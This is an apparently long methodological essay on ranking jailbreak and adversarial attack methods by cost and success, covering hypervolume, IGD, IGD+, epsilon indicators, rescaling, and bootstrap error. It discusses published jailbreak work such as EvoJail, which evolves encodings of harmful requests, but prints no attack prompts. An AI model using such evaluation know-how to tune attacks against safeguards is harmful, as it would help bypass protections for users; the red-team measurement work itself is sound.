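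Now suppose the red team also reports a setting where Method A succeeds on 88% of requests for $75. This is close to a setting A already had, and it raises A's hypervolume with a $100 limit only from 3,900 to 4,190, still below B's 4,450. But the new setting also joins the reference set, at distance 0 from A and 39.4 from B. A's IGD therefore falls to 14.3 and B's rises to 23.2, although B has not changed.

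Only a small part of that gap reflects a better attack. Against the original four points, the new setting would lower A's score from 19.2 to 17.8 and leave B's at 19.2. The rest of the gap comes from adding a reference point that A matches by definition. If the team reported ten settings close to this one, A would score about 5 and B about 34. Pooling therefore rewards a method for having many reported settings, even when they offer attackers almost nothing new.

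### How a weaker attack can win

IGD can also contradict dominance. For example, a fixed reference set might contain two points, 0% success at $0 and 100% success at $100. An attack that succeeds on 50% of requests for $50 has an IGD of 70.7, its distance from each point. An attack that succeeds on 80% for $20 is better on both objectives, but its IGD is worse, at 82.5, because it is farther from both points.

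The fault lies in the straight-line distance, which counts the stronger attack's higher success rate as a defect. That attack costs $20 more than the reference point at $0, but its success rate is 80 percentage points higher.

Pooling only two methods prevents this error. If one front is better than the other, its points make up the whole reference set and it scores 0. A third method can reintroduce the error. Suppose the pool also contains a method with success rates of 1%, 2%, 98% and 99% at prices of $1, $2, $98 and $99. The 50% attack then scores 63.4 and the 80% attack 64.5, so the weaker attack again gets the better (lower) score.

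An outdated reference set has a similar effect. If the reference set is last year's best attack, with 70% success for $40, a copy of that attack scores a perfect 0, while a new attack with 95% success for $10 scores 39.1. *Agentic Optimization* (2026), a study of language-model agents that solve engineering design problems, set aside a published 65-point reference front for a car design problem because every method it tested dominated that front.

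### IGD+ counts only shortfalls

Ishibuchi, Masuda and colleagues (2015), in *Modified Distance Calculation in Generational Distance and Inverted Generational Distance*, corrected the distance by ignoring any objective on which the setting is at least as good as the reference point. With lower values better on every objective i, the new distance is

d⁺(r, s) = √(Σ over i of max(sᵢ − rᵢ, 0)²),

and the average of these distances is called IGD+. In the example with two fixed reference points, the 50% attack costs $50 more than one point and fails 50 points more often than the other, so it scores 50. The 80% attack has shortfalls of $20 and 20 points, so it scores 20 and wins.

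With the original four results as the reference set, the shortfalls for Methods A and B are the additive gaps from the epsilon calculation, which are 20 and 40 for A and 25 and 20 for B. IGD+ averages each method's shortfalls over all four reference points, including the two that the method matches exactly. The average is 15.0 for A and 11.3 for B, so B ranks first.

IGD+ is weakly Pareto-compliant, which means that a better front never gets a worse score. For every setting in the worse front, the better front has one that is at least as good on each objective. That setting's shortfall from any reference point can't be larger, so the better front's average shortfall can't be larger either.

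The compliance isn't strict, unlike that of hypervolume, because a new setting can improve a front without being the closest to any reference point. Suppose Method B gains a setting with 60% success for $38. This improves B's front, because attackers with $38 or $39 could previously get only 50%. But B's existing settings are closer to both of A's, so B's IGD+ stays at 11.3 if the reference set is unchanged. IGD+ also stays the same when attacks improve beyond the reference set. Last year's 70% attack and the new 95% attack would both score 0, so IGD+ would no longer favour the old one, but it wouldn't reflect the improvement either.

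Using IGD+ doesn't remove the distortion from pooling either. When Method A reports the extra setting at $75 and it is added to the reference set, the IGD+ scores become 11.0 for A and 12.6 for B, and the ranking reverses. Against the original four points, B would still lead, with 11.3 to A's 13.8.

### Experiments with reference sets

In their 2014 paper, Ishibuchi and colleagues showed that changing one algorithm can reverse the IGD ranking of two others. They ran three optimisation algorithms 100 times each on problems with two to ten objectives, then pooled the results to make a reference set. Two of the algorithms were a standard version of NSGA-II and a version focused on the centre of the front. On the six-objective problem, the standard version had the better IGD, 1,192 against 1,690. The researchers then changed a setting in the third algorithm and pooled the results again. This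 time the focused version had the better IGD, 1,334 against 1,454, although the results from both versions of NSGA-II were the same as before.

The third algorithm had originally found widely spread results, which made the reference set wide and favoured the standard version. After the change, its results were closer together. Even when the third algorithm was given 50 times as much computation, its setting still changed the winner on the problems with eight and ten objectives.

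IGD+, which counts only shortfalls, gave much more stable rankings. On four of the five problems, the same version of NSGA-II scored better with all four pooled reference sets. On the fifth, which had four objectives, one reference set reversed the ranking given by the other three, but by a small margin. This is good evidence for preferring IGD+ to IGD. However, the two versions differed far more in spread than in how many points they reported, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of padding that helped Method A.

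Li and colleagues built a smaller case in which one set of results had three points across the whole front and another had two points between them. When the reference set came from those two sets, the first had the better IGD, 1.41 against 2.12. Adding a third set, similar to the second, reversed the order, with the first now at 1.82 and the second at 1.72. Pooling in effect favours whatever part of the front most methods happened to explore. If a red team tries five cheap template attacks and one expensive search, pooling would tend to give the search a worse score for exploring a different part of the front.

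#### Are more reference points better?

A dense, evenly spaced reference set avoids much of this but has its own bias. Ishibuchi and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on fair comparison, compared three sets of 78 points on a triangular front. The first covered the whole triangle evenly, the second contained only points inside it, and the third had no points on one edge.

| Reference points | Whole triangle | Inside only | One edge bare |
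|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 78 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| 91 | 0.042 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| 20,100 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

With 78 reference points, the first set scored best because it was identical to the reference set. With 91, the third set scored best because each of its points coincided with a reference point. With 20,100, such matches hardly affected the scores, and the set with no points on the boundary scored best.

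IGD favours points a little short of the ends of a front, because a point at the very end has reference points on only one side and so is close to fewer of them. This is why the best pair on the straight-line attack sits at $25 and $75. IGD doesn't favour fronts bunched in the centre, which score badly against a wide reference set. Like hypervolume, it can therefore give little weight to the cheapest attack and the most successful one.

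The number of points needed for a dense reference set also grows quickly with the number of objectives. Ishibuchi and colleagues calculated that, with 20 equal steps along each edge of a flat front, a reference set needs 21 points for two objectives, 231 for three and 1,771 for four. A computer can easily handle that many points, but a red team would have to know where the front lies before it could place them.

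### AttackBench and the best of many attacks

A pooled reference can take forms other than a list of equally weighted points. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks that make an image classifier give a wrong answer by altering the image slightly. For each image, they recorded the smallest alteration with which each attack succeeded, then took the smallest across all attacks. They treated these minimums as the results of a single imaginary best attack.

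The score, called optimality, uses areas rather than distances. For each attack, the researchers plot the share of images the model still classifies correctly against the size of alteration allowed. A stronger attack makes this curve fall at smaller sizes. They measure the area between the curve and the model's accuracy on unaltered images, up to the size at which the imaginary attack fools the model on every image. Dividing this area by the same area for the imaginary attack gives a score from 0 to 1.

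Suppose one attack needs alterations of size 1, 4 and 5 to fool a model on three images, and another needs 4, 2 and 5. The imaginary attack uses the smaller size for each image, so it needs 1, 2 and 5, and the limit is 5. The first attack's alterations are 4, 1 and 0 below the limit, a total of 5. The total is 4 for the second attack and 7 for the imaginary one. Dividing the two real attacks' totals by 7 gives scores of 71% and 57%.

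This is a hypervolume with success and size of alteration as its two objectives, divided by the hypervolume of the pooled best. A near-copy of an existing attack barely changes the pooled best, so padding doesn't help the way it does with IGD. A much better attack lowers the existing attacks' scores. If a new attack could fool the model on the second image with an alteration of size 1, the two scores would fall to 63% and 50%. On a single model, the order of the old attacks can change only if the new attack also lowers the limit, which acts like the cost limit in the example of Methods A and B. But Cinà and colleagues average the scores over several models, and the order of those averages can change even when the limits stay the same. They store the curves, so they can recalculate the scores after adding a new attack without rerunning the old ones.

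The benchmark tests 20 attacks, in 102 implementations, on nine models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. No attack scored 100%. Among attacks that try to alter as few values as possible, σ-zero scored highest on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with 98.4%, and the next best scored 85.3%.

Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attacks. In one test, the attack APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but about 26% in a library that restarted it five times, which used up its passes early. In another, the original code scored 39.1% and a different library's version scored 97%. A red team that reports a score for a method has therefore tested only one implementation of it.

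The imaginary attack is an estimate of what is possible, but no attacker with the same limit could match it. In the largest group, it combines 42 implementations, which together could use up to 84,000 passes per image. The score also leaves out running time. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, APGD scored 98.0% in one category and PDPGD scored 97.3%, but APGD took three times as long.

A red team could build a similar score for jailbreaks by recording the lowest cost at which each method succeeded on each request. But jailbreaks often succeed partly by chance, so the lowest-cost success in a large pool may have been luck, and the team would need to rerun it before using it as a standard.

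### When is IGD defensible?

IGD suits a red team best when the reference set is known and the team only needs to know how well a smaller set represents it. Suppose a team has tested 36 settings of one attack method and wants five to rerun on every new version of a system. The front from the full test is the right reference set by construction, and the set of five with the lowest IGD+ would represent it well on average. The team should add the cheapest useful setting and the most successful one by hand, because selecting by an average may leave them out.

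IGD is harder to justify for comparing rival attack methods. Li and colleagues consider it suitable only when a dense, evenly spread picture of the true front exists and neither set of results is better in terms of Pareto dominance. Egele, Chang and colleagues warn in *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) that a reference set covering the whole front can be impossible to obtain in real applications. The warning also applies to IGD+.

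A team that still wants to use a distance measure should choose IGD+, fix the reference set before testing the methods it wants to compare, and publish the set's points. If it has to build the set by pooling results, it can draw on more runs than it reports, as *Agentic Optimization* did, and merge near-duplicates so that each part of the front counts about equally. Li and colleagues suggest a similar clustering step but note that it raises the question of how to form the clusters. For Methods A and B, hypervolume is easier to defend because its cost limit is one number that a critic can dispute, whereas a reference set involves a separate judgement about every point.

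## How do scaling and the list of competitors change the ranking?

IGD and the additive epsilon indicator both combine dollars with percentage points, and so far $1 has counted the same as one point purely for convenience. Instead of choosing a rate, teams usually normalize, rescaling objectives with different units to a common range before computing an indicator. But normalizing also implies a rate, and some methods derive it from the results that the team wants to compare.

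### Three ways to rescale costs

Min-max scaling replaces each value x with

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the data. Fixed-range scaling uses the same formula, but the team chooses the two limits before the test, for example $0 and $100. Logarithmic scaling replaces each cost with its logarithm, so $10 becomes 1, $100 becomes 2, and every doubling of the price is the same step of about 0.30.

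Min-max scaling can greatly lower the score of a method with extreme results. Of the four results in the example, Method A's cheap setting has the lowest cost and the highest failure rate, so its scaled cost is 0 and its scaled failure rate is 1. A's expensive setting has the highest cost and the lowest failure rate, so its scaled values are reversed. If the reference point is at 1 on both axes, each setting matches it on one axis, so Method A's hypervolume is zero, against 0.40 for Method B. With fixed ranges of $0 to $100 and 0% to 100%, Method A scores 0.39 and Method B scores 0.45.

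Moving the reference point out to 1.1 gives Method A some credit, but it still trails by 0.21 to 0.55. On the original axes, this reference point is at $87 and 24% success. Min-max scaling has raised the success floor as well as setting the cost limit, so A's cheap setting gets credit for only 6 of its 30 percentage points.

### What leaves each ranking unchanged

Some kinds of rescaling can't affect some indicators. The table assumes that the team rescales hypervolume's reference point and IGD's reference set along with the results.

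| Basis of the ranking | Adding a constant to one axis | Changing the units of one axis | Taking logarithms of one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hypervolume | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Additive epsilon | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Multiplicative epsilon | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| IGD and IGD+ | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |

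Switching from dollars to cents makes every hypervolume rectangle 100 times wider, so Method B still leads, by 445,000 to 390,000. The same switch reverses the additive epsilon ranking. In dollars, Method A needed an improvement of 40 and Method B needed 25, so B ranked first. In cents, A still needs 40, because its cheap setting costs less than both of B's settings and falls short only on success. B now needs 2,500, because its cheapest setting costs 2,500 cents more than A's.

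The multiplicative form has the opposite weakness, because adding the same amount to every cost can change the ranking. With success rates instead of failure rates, Method A needs a factor of 2 and Method B a factor of 3.5. If the team then adds $50 per request to every setting for overheads it had left out, the factors fall to 1.53 for A and 1.42 for B, so B ranks first. Min-max scaling can have the same effect because it subtracts a constant. It also turns the lowest cost into zero, and the multiplicative form doesn't work with zero costs.

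None of the three changes affects which attacks dominate others. Egele and colleagues prove that the Pareto front stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of values on each axis. An attack that is at least as good as another on every objective remains so whatever the units.

### Equal dollars or equal doublings?

With the cost limit held at $100, Method B leads on hypervolume by 4,450 to 3,900 when cost is in dollars. In log10 dollars, the limit becomes 2 and Method A leads:

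- Method A: 0.903 × 30 + 0.097 × 90 = 35.8
- Method B: 0.058 × 50 + 0.398 × 70 = 30.8

Each width is the logarithm of a ratio of two prices. For example, 0.903 is the logarithm of $80 divided by $10.

The ranking reverses because the two scales imply different distributions of attackers' budgets. Hypervolume in dollars gives the average success rate if every dollar amount is equally likely. On the logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget is equally likely, so as many attackers have $10 to $20 as have $20 to $40 or $40 to $80. The table compares the two assumptions for budgets between $10 and $100.

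| Budget | Share of attackers, equal dollars | Share of attackers, equal doublings | Better method |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $10 to $35 | 28% | 54% | A |
| $35 to $80 | 50% | 36% | B |
| $80 to $100 | 22% | 10% | A |

*Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) points out that hypervolume implicitly treats a linear change in one objective as equivalent to a linear change in another. The paper therefore also tests its algorithms on a generalized hypervolume with other scales. Giving each doubling of attack cost equal weight is probably more realistic if attackers range from hobbyists to organised criminals, whose budgets differ by large multiples. Giving each dollar equal weight may be closer if the defender expects a fairly uniform group.

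The logarithmic scale makes the upper limit matter less in this example. On the dollar scale, the lead changes at limits of $56.25 and $127.50, but on the logarithmic scale, Method A leads at every limit above $10.

The minimum budget matters more, however. At a minimum of $14.75, A loses enough of its early advantage for the two methods to tie, and B leads at any minimum between that and about $71. A leads again above about $72, because most of the remaining attackers can afford its $80 setting. In dollars, raising the minimum towards $35 only extends B's lead.

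Very cheap attacks can also distort a logarithmic score, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. Suppose Method B gains a setting that succeeds on 2% of requests for a tenth of a cent. Its score in dollars rises by only 70, but its logarithmic score rises by 9.1 to 39.8, overtaking A's 35.8. The team can prevent this by starting the axis at the smallest budget it cares about. If that is $10, the new setting adds only 1.1.

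### How a third method reverses the first two

When a team sets its scale from its own results, adding a method can reverse the ranking of two others whose results haven't changed. Suppose the team divides every cost by the largest cost in its results and puts the reference point at that maximum. With only Methods A and B, the largest cost is $80. If the team then tests Method C, which succeeds on 95% of requests at $400 each, the team now divides every cost by $400.

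The table shows the scores for A and B before and after adding C. Scaled costs run from 0 to 1 for hypervolume and from 0 to 100 for the additive epsilon indicator and IGD+, to match percentage points. IGD+ uses the original four results as its reference set throughout.

| Indicator | A and B alone | With C in the test | Change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | A 0.26, B 0.38 | A 0.77, B 0.64 | B to A |
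| Additive epsilon (lower is better) | A 40, B 31.25 | A 11.25, B 20 | B to A |
| IGD+ (lower is better) | A 15.0, B 12.8 | A 5.3, B 6.6 | B to A |
| Multiplicative epsilon (lower is better) | A 2, B 3.5 | A 2, B 3.5 | None |

Method C has the highest success rate of the three, yet its hypervolume is zero because its cost equals the limit. An attack that cost $400 and never worked would have reversed the ranking of A and B in the same way.

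The reversals have different causes. The hypervolume ranking reverses because the reference point moves out with the largest cost. Dividing by $400 instead of $80 has no effect by itself. Any newcomer that costs more than $127.50 puts A ahead. The additive epsilon ranking reverses because the division shrinks every cost gap to a fifth of its previous size while success gaps stay the same; this indicator has no reference point. A benefits most because its main weakness was the high price of its successful setting. This reversal needs a newcomer that costs more than $225. If C cost $150, hypervolume would put A first and the additive epsilon indicator would still put B first.

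Egele and colleagues warn of the same problem in tuning machine learning models. A few failed runs with extreme values can determine both the scale and the reference point, and most of the measured area then lies far from any useful result. They also warn that the objective with the largest scale can hide improvements in the others. A distant reference point can cause this for hypervolume, but a change of units alone can't.

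#### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

These reversals violate what voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options depend only on those two and not on which others are available.

*Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) shows that common methods for comparing optimization algorithms can also reverse the order of two algorithms when others join the comparison. Its constructed example scores 100 algorithms on 500 problems, with lower scores better. On the first 100 problems, algorithm A scores 1 and algorithm B scores 99. On the other 400, A scores 99 and B scores 98. When A and B are compared alongside one weak rival, B ranks ahead of A, with an average rank of 1.2 against 1.8. When the other 97 algorithms join, most of them score between A and B on the first 100 problems, and all of them beat both on the rest. A then ranks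 ahead of B, with an average rank of 79.4 against 98.2.

Both results were statistically significant, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem. The result of a Bayesian method based on pairwise comparisons also reversed, from an 80% chance that B is better to a 99.9% chance that A is. Ranks among a few algorithms don't show that A wins by 98 points and loses by only one. Jing and Liu propose ranking each algorithm against all possible algorithms, which they estimate by sampling. A red team can't easily do this, because nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of all possible attacks.

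Quantile scaling, which Egele and colleagues use to limit the effect of outliers, also depends on the list of competitors. It replaces each value with the share of observed values that are no higher. The most expensive attack in a test therefore has the same scaled cost whether it costs $90 or $400. But the scaled gap between two values grows with the number of attacks the team happened to try between them.

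In the example, quantile scaling turns the four costs into 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If success stays in percentage points and the cost limit is 1, Method B leads on hypervolume by 30 to 22.5. If the team then adds three attacks that cost $12, $15 and $20 and each succeed on 5% of requests, A takes the lead by 25.7 to 17.1, even though A's $10 setting dominates all three. The lead changes because the new attacks stretch the part of the scale between $10 and $35, where only A is affordable. Using quantile scaling amounts to assuming that attackers' budgets have the same distribution as the prices of the attacks in the test.

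A new method is sometimes relevant. If Method C exists because a real criminal group paid $400 per request for it, the defender has learned something about attackers' budgets and may want a higher limit. That evidence would justify raising the limit, but a $400 attack that the red team invented should not.

### EvoJail and its observed ranges

Such effects can be hard to check for in a published jailbreak comparison, and *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It presents EvoJail, which uses a language model to evolve ways of encoding harmful requests. EvoJail's two objectives are a high attack success rate and low perplexity.

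The perplexity is calculated with GPT-2 XL on the target's response, not on the attacker's prompt. Hong and colleagues take a low value as a sign of a stealthy attack, but a filter that scans prompts would score different text. An encoded prompt can look very strange and still produce a fluent answer. A fluent refusal also has low perplexity, so the measure is informative about an attack only when the attack succeeds. It is better understood as a measure of output quality than of stealth.

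Hong and colleagues compared EvoJail with six existing methods in 18 scenarios, each pairing one of three target models with one of six groups of ten requests. EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in 15 scenarios. CodeAttack had the highest in the other three, all on GPT-4.1 Nano. In the closest of these, CodeAttack scored 0.551 and EvoJail 0.548. Four of EvoJail's wins were by less than 0.05, and three of those were also on GPT-4.1 Nano.

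Before computing hypervolume, the researchers scaled both objectives by their "empirical value ranges in the experiments". The paper doesn't give the ranges or explain whether each scenario had its own. The upper end of the perplexity range could determine which attack ranks first in close scenarios. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of requests with a response perplexity of 5, and another succeeds on 70% with a perplexity of 15. If perplexity is scaled from 0 to 50 and the reference point is at the top of that range, the more fluent attack has the larger hypervolume, 0.54 to 0.49. The more successful attack takes the lead once the top of the range exceeds 75, and at 200 it leads by 0.65 to 0.59.

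The range may well depend on a weak competitor. Cipher, one of the six existing methods, never scored above 0.111, and the paper prints two of its responses, both garbled. Garbled text usually has very high perplexity. If Cipher's responses set the top of the range, it would have the same role as Method C, and leaving it out could change the order of EvoJail and CodeAttack. Readers can't tell whether it would, because the paper gives neither the ranges nor a list of the points on each front.

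The paper also doesn't state how many points each method contributed. EvoJail tried about 200 candidates on the requests in each scenario, in 20 rounds of ten, while the existing methods ran with their default configurations. Hypervolume tends to rise with the number of settings, so some of EvoJail's lead could come from having more of them. On requests that EvoJail hadn't used in its search, it won all four comparisons on the two Llama models and lost both on GPT-4.1 Nano, scoring 0.676 against 0.688 and 0.549 against 0.610.

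Hong and colleagues report that EvoJail's front dominated every competitor's in four scenarios, three on Llama 2 7B and one on Llama 3.1 8B, so no choice of scaling range could put a competitor ahead in those. However, the paper later lists the three Llama 2 7B scenarios among those without strict dominance. A table of the raw points would resolve this inconsistency and let readers recompute the other 14 comparisons with any range.

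### When do the indicators agree?

A team unsure of its scaling might compute several indicators and trust the ranking if they agree. In *Consistencies and Contradictions of Performance Metrics in Multiobjective Optimization*, Jiang, Ong and colleagues studied how often indicators agree. They used artificial fronts with two, three and four objectives, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, and placed two sets of points on each front. One set followed evenly spaced weights, and the other was designed to have a high hypervolume. They then checked whether the second set also scored better on other indicators as the shape of the front changed.

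The additive epsilon indicator mostly agreed with hypervolume, except on some strongly curved fronts with three or four objectives. IGD mostly agreed with hypervolume on convex fronts, which bulge towards the ideal point, but contradicted it on clearly concave fronts, which bulge away from that point. On concave fronts with two objectives, the difference in hypervolume between the two sets correlated at 0.996 with the difference in epsilon scores and at −0.934 with the difference in IGD.

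For attacks, a convex front means that success rises quickly with the first few dollars and then levels off, which is the usual pattern when an attacker makes more attempts. A concave front means that success stays low until the attacker has spent a lot, as might happen with an attack that needs a long search before it works. Hypervolume and IGD are more likely to disagree about concave fronts, because hypervolume favours points near the middle and IGD penalises poor coverage of the ends.

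These results are only a rough guide for red teams. Jiang and colleagues gave both sets the same number of points, between 25 and 220, and put every point on a known, symmetrical front. A red team has a handful of settings per method, often a different number for each, and doesn't know where the best possible front lies. With Methods A and B, the two forms of the epsilon indicator already give conflicting results.

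Indicators can also agree because they share a scale. Before the team added Method C to the test, hypervolume, the additive epsilon indicator and IGD+ all ranked B first, and the multiplicative epsilon indicator ranked A first. Afterwards, all four ranked A first. Three of the four rankings changed because the team divided costs by a larger number, so the agreement is weaker support for A than it appears. Checking several indicators is more informative if the team also varies the scale.

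A ranking that combines several indicators can still change when a competitor is added. *A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) treats the indicators as objectives, pools the scores of all the algorithms and sorts them into levels. The first level contains the scores that no other score dominates, the second contains those that only first-level scores dominate, and so on. Suppose algorithms A and B are both on the first level because each is better on one indicator. Adding a third algorithm that beats A, but not B, on every indicator pushes A down a level and breaks the tie.

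### Scales that don't depend on the results

A team can prevent these reversals by fixing the scale and reference point before testing. *HEMO*, a paper on combinatorial optimization, does this for hypervolume. It lists reference and ideal points for each type and size of problem, and uses the same points for every method.

Some of these limits come from the problem itself. In one delivery problem, a vehicle travels between points in a square with sides of length 1. No two points in the square are more than √2 apart, so a route with n legs can't be longer than n√2. The paper sets the distance limit 10% above that, which is about 31.1 for 20 points.

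For scheduling problems, the paper divides each result by the time it would take to run every operation one after another, each on its slowest eligible machine. If three operations take at most 4, 6 and 10 hours, the divisor is 20, and a schedule that finishes in 12 hours scores 0.6. Adding a competitor can't change the divisor, so it can't change how the existing methods rank by hypervolume. It can change how they rank by IGD when the paper has to pool the methods' results to make a reference front.

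Attack costs have no such physical maximum, but a red team can still scale them by a figure from outside the test, such as the $100 limit from a threat model or the price of hiring an expert to attempt the request by hand. With the $100 limit, Method B leads 0.45 to 0.39 whether or not Method C is in the test.

A fixed scale also clarifies what a defender is asking for. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) examines searches that concentrate on the part of a front that a decision maker cares about. Under two of the paper's three definitions, that part can differ markedly between the original and normalized scales. The search algorithms also had great difficulty finding the normalized version under those two definitions, because they estimated the front's best and worst values poorly. The paper advises decision makers to specify which scale they mean.

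The same ambiguity can arise when a defender asks a red team for the attack closest to 60% success at $20. The closest is Method B's $35 setting if $1 counts the same as one percentage point, but Method A's $10 setting if one cent does. The defender therefore needs to say how many dollars count the same as one percentage point of success.

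## How large must a difference be to count?

In the rankings so far, we have treated each success rate as exact. A real red team estimates these rates from a limited list of requests, and another list would give slightly different rates and a different hypervolume.

Suppose the team tested each of the four settings in the example on a separate set of 100 independent requests. A success rate p measured on n requests has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). If costs are fixed, hypervolume is a weighted sum of these rates. Each setting's weight is the width, in dollars, of the budget range where it is the method's best setting, up to the $100 limit.

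| Setting | Success rate | Standard error (points) | Weight | Error in hypervolume |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, cheap | 30% | 4.6 | 70 | 321 |
| A, expensive | 90% | 3.0 | 20 | 60 |
| B, cheap | 50% | 5.0 | 5 | 25 |
| B, expensive | 70% | 4.6 | 60 | 275 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(321² + 60² + 25² + 275²) ≈ 430

Method B's lead of 550 is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −290 to 1,390, so Method A could be ahead. The team would need about 230 requests per setting for a lead of 550 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Even then, if the true lead were 550, the measured lead would reach that threshold only about half the time.

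Errors in cost add to this. If the $80 price is an average with a standard error of $5, it contributes a standard error of 300 to Method A's hypervolume, because each dollar changes the hypervolume by 60. The combined standard error rises to about 520.

Noise can also shift an indicator in one direction. Method A's additive epsilon score of 40 comes from a tie between a 40-point gap in success and a $40 gap in cost. The score falls if chance narrows the gap in success, but it stays at 40 if chance widens that gap, because the expensive setting still caps it. With 100 requests per setting, A's score would average about 37.

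### Testing both methods on the same requests

Red teams usually test every method on the same list of requests, so the errors in their scores aren't independent. If the list happens to be easy, both methods score too high, and part of the error cancels when the team subtracts one hypervolume from the other. Suppose that whenever a setting succeeds on a request, every setting with a higher success rate does too, so the other three settings all succeed on the 30% of requests that A's cheap setting succeeds on. The standard error of B's lead is then about 310 instead of 430.

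Using the same requests for A and B can also increase the standard error. If B's expensive setting succeeded on exactly the requests where A's cheap setting failed, and the other results were independent, the standard error would be about 600.

A paired bootstrap estimates the error without assuming either pattern. The team draws 100 requests at random from its list of 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all four results for each request it draws. It then recalculates both hypervolumes and subtracts one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate confidence interval.

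He and his colleagues resampled requests 2,000 times in this way, using the same draw for every attack and recalculating each curve of success against calls. They published an interval for each attack. Some of these intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that the difference between two attacks is due to chance, because the attacks were tested on the same requests. To check whether it is, a team should bootstrap the difference itself.

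The gain from pairing can be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions and models that score about 50%. If the analysis treats the two models' results as independent, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

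Averaging over repeated runs helps because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this variation was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. A red team may therefore gain more from rerunning its attacks on the same requests than its single-run results suggest, although reruns can't correct for an unrepresentative list of requests.

If the team has several runs per request, the bootstrap should draw requests first and then runs within each request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends accounting for groups of related questions. Ten wordings of each of ten harmful requests give much less information than 100 unrelated requests, so the bootstrap should draw whole groups of wordings.

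### Why a front keeps the luckiest settings

Suppose a red team tries 20 settings that each truly succeed half the time. With 100 requests per setting, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will score about 59% on average. The extra 9 points come from picking the setting with the most favourable error, even though each individual measurement is sound.

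Building a front means picking the highest measured success rate at every budget. If 20 settings differ in cost but work equally well, only the cheapest belongs on the true front. The measured front would typically contain three or four, because some costlier settings would score slightly higher by luck. This would make the hypervolume too high, and more so for a method tested at 20 settings than for one tested at two. Bootstrapping doesn't remove this bias, because every resample is drawn from the same lucky results.

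Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, shows that noise can improve scores on standard indicators. He added random errors of increasing size to one set of results. The IGD+ score improved from 6.42 to 4.23 (lower is better), although the true results hadn't changed. Branke's alternative lets an imaginary decision maker choose from the noisy results, then scores the true quality of the choice. That score worsened from 6.44 to 8.32 as the noise grew. Calculating it requires the true values, which a red team can only approximate with more testing.

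A good setting can also drop off the front by chance. If B's $40 setting happened to score below its $35 setting, it would look dominated, and a team that published only the front would leave it out.

#### How much of the lead is luck?

When settings really differ, only part of the winner's advantage is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement as

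(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured rates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws. For the 20 identical settings, h² is 0, σ is 5 and κ is 1.87, which gives the 9 points above. If the true rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, σ would be about 7.1 and h² would be 0.5. The winner would then measure about 63% and truly succeed on about 57%.

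Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the models reused the same 16 test items throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, they were 1 to 5 points higher.

### Choose on one set, measure on another

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of requests and measure them on another. In the example with 20 identical settings, the winner would average 50% on the second set, which is its true rate. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items were enough to remove the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

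For a front, the team has to fix both the list of settings and the setting an attacker would choose at each budget. It should make those choices for each budget on the first set and keep them when it computes hypervolume on the second. Picking the best measured setting at each budget again on the second set would bring back some of the bias.

Splitting the list leaves fewer requests for choosing and for measuring. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on any one split by repeating the split many times, choosing on one part and measuring on the other, then averaging the results. The method, SIREN, estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing and deploying performs, rather than how well one winner does.

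However, a red team would have to adjust SIREN before using it. In the main experiments, it gives every candidate some weight, and a setting with 90% success would get only about 1.5 times the weight of one with 50%. That is closer to averaging the settings than to modelling an attacker who always uses the best one. A sharper rule would describe that attacker better, but Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores.

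### What repeated runs show

Some attacks search for a good prompt or setting, and the search may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so the team gets a different front each time. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language model designs, notes that drawing all the fronts on one plot isn't enough to show how they vary, and uses the empirical attainment function instead.

For r runs, this function gives each combination of cost c and success s the value

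α(c, s) = (number of runs with a setting that costs at most c and succeeds at least s) / r.

Suppose a red team runs two attacks ten times each. The steady attack reaches 50% success for $40 in every run. The erratic attack reaches 100% for $40 in five runs and fails completely in the other five. With a $100 cost limit, both have an average hypervolume of 3,000.

| Combination | Steady attack | Erratic attack |
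|---|---:|---:|
| At least 50% success for $40 | 10 of 10 runs | 5 of 10 runs |
| 100% success for $40 | 0 of 10 runs | 5 of 10 runs |

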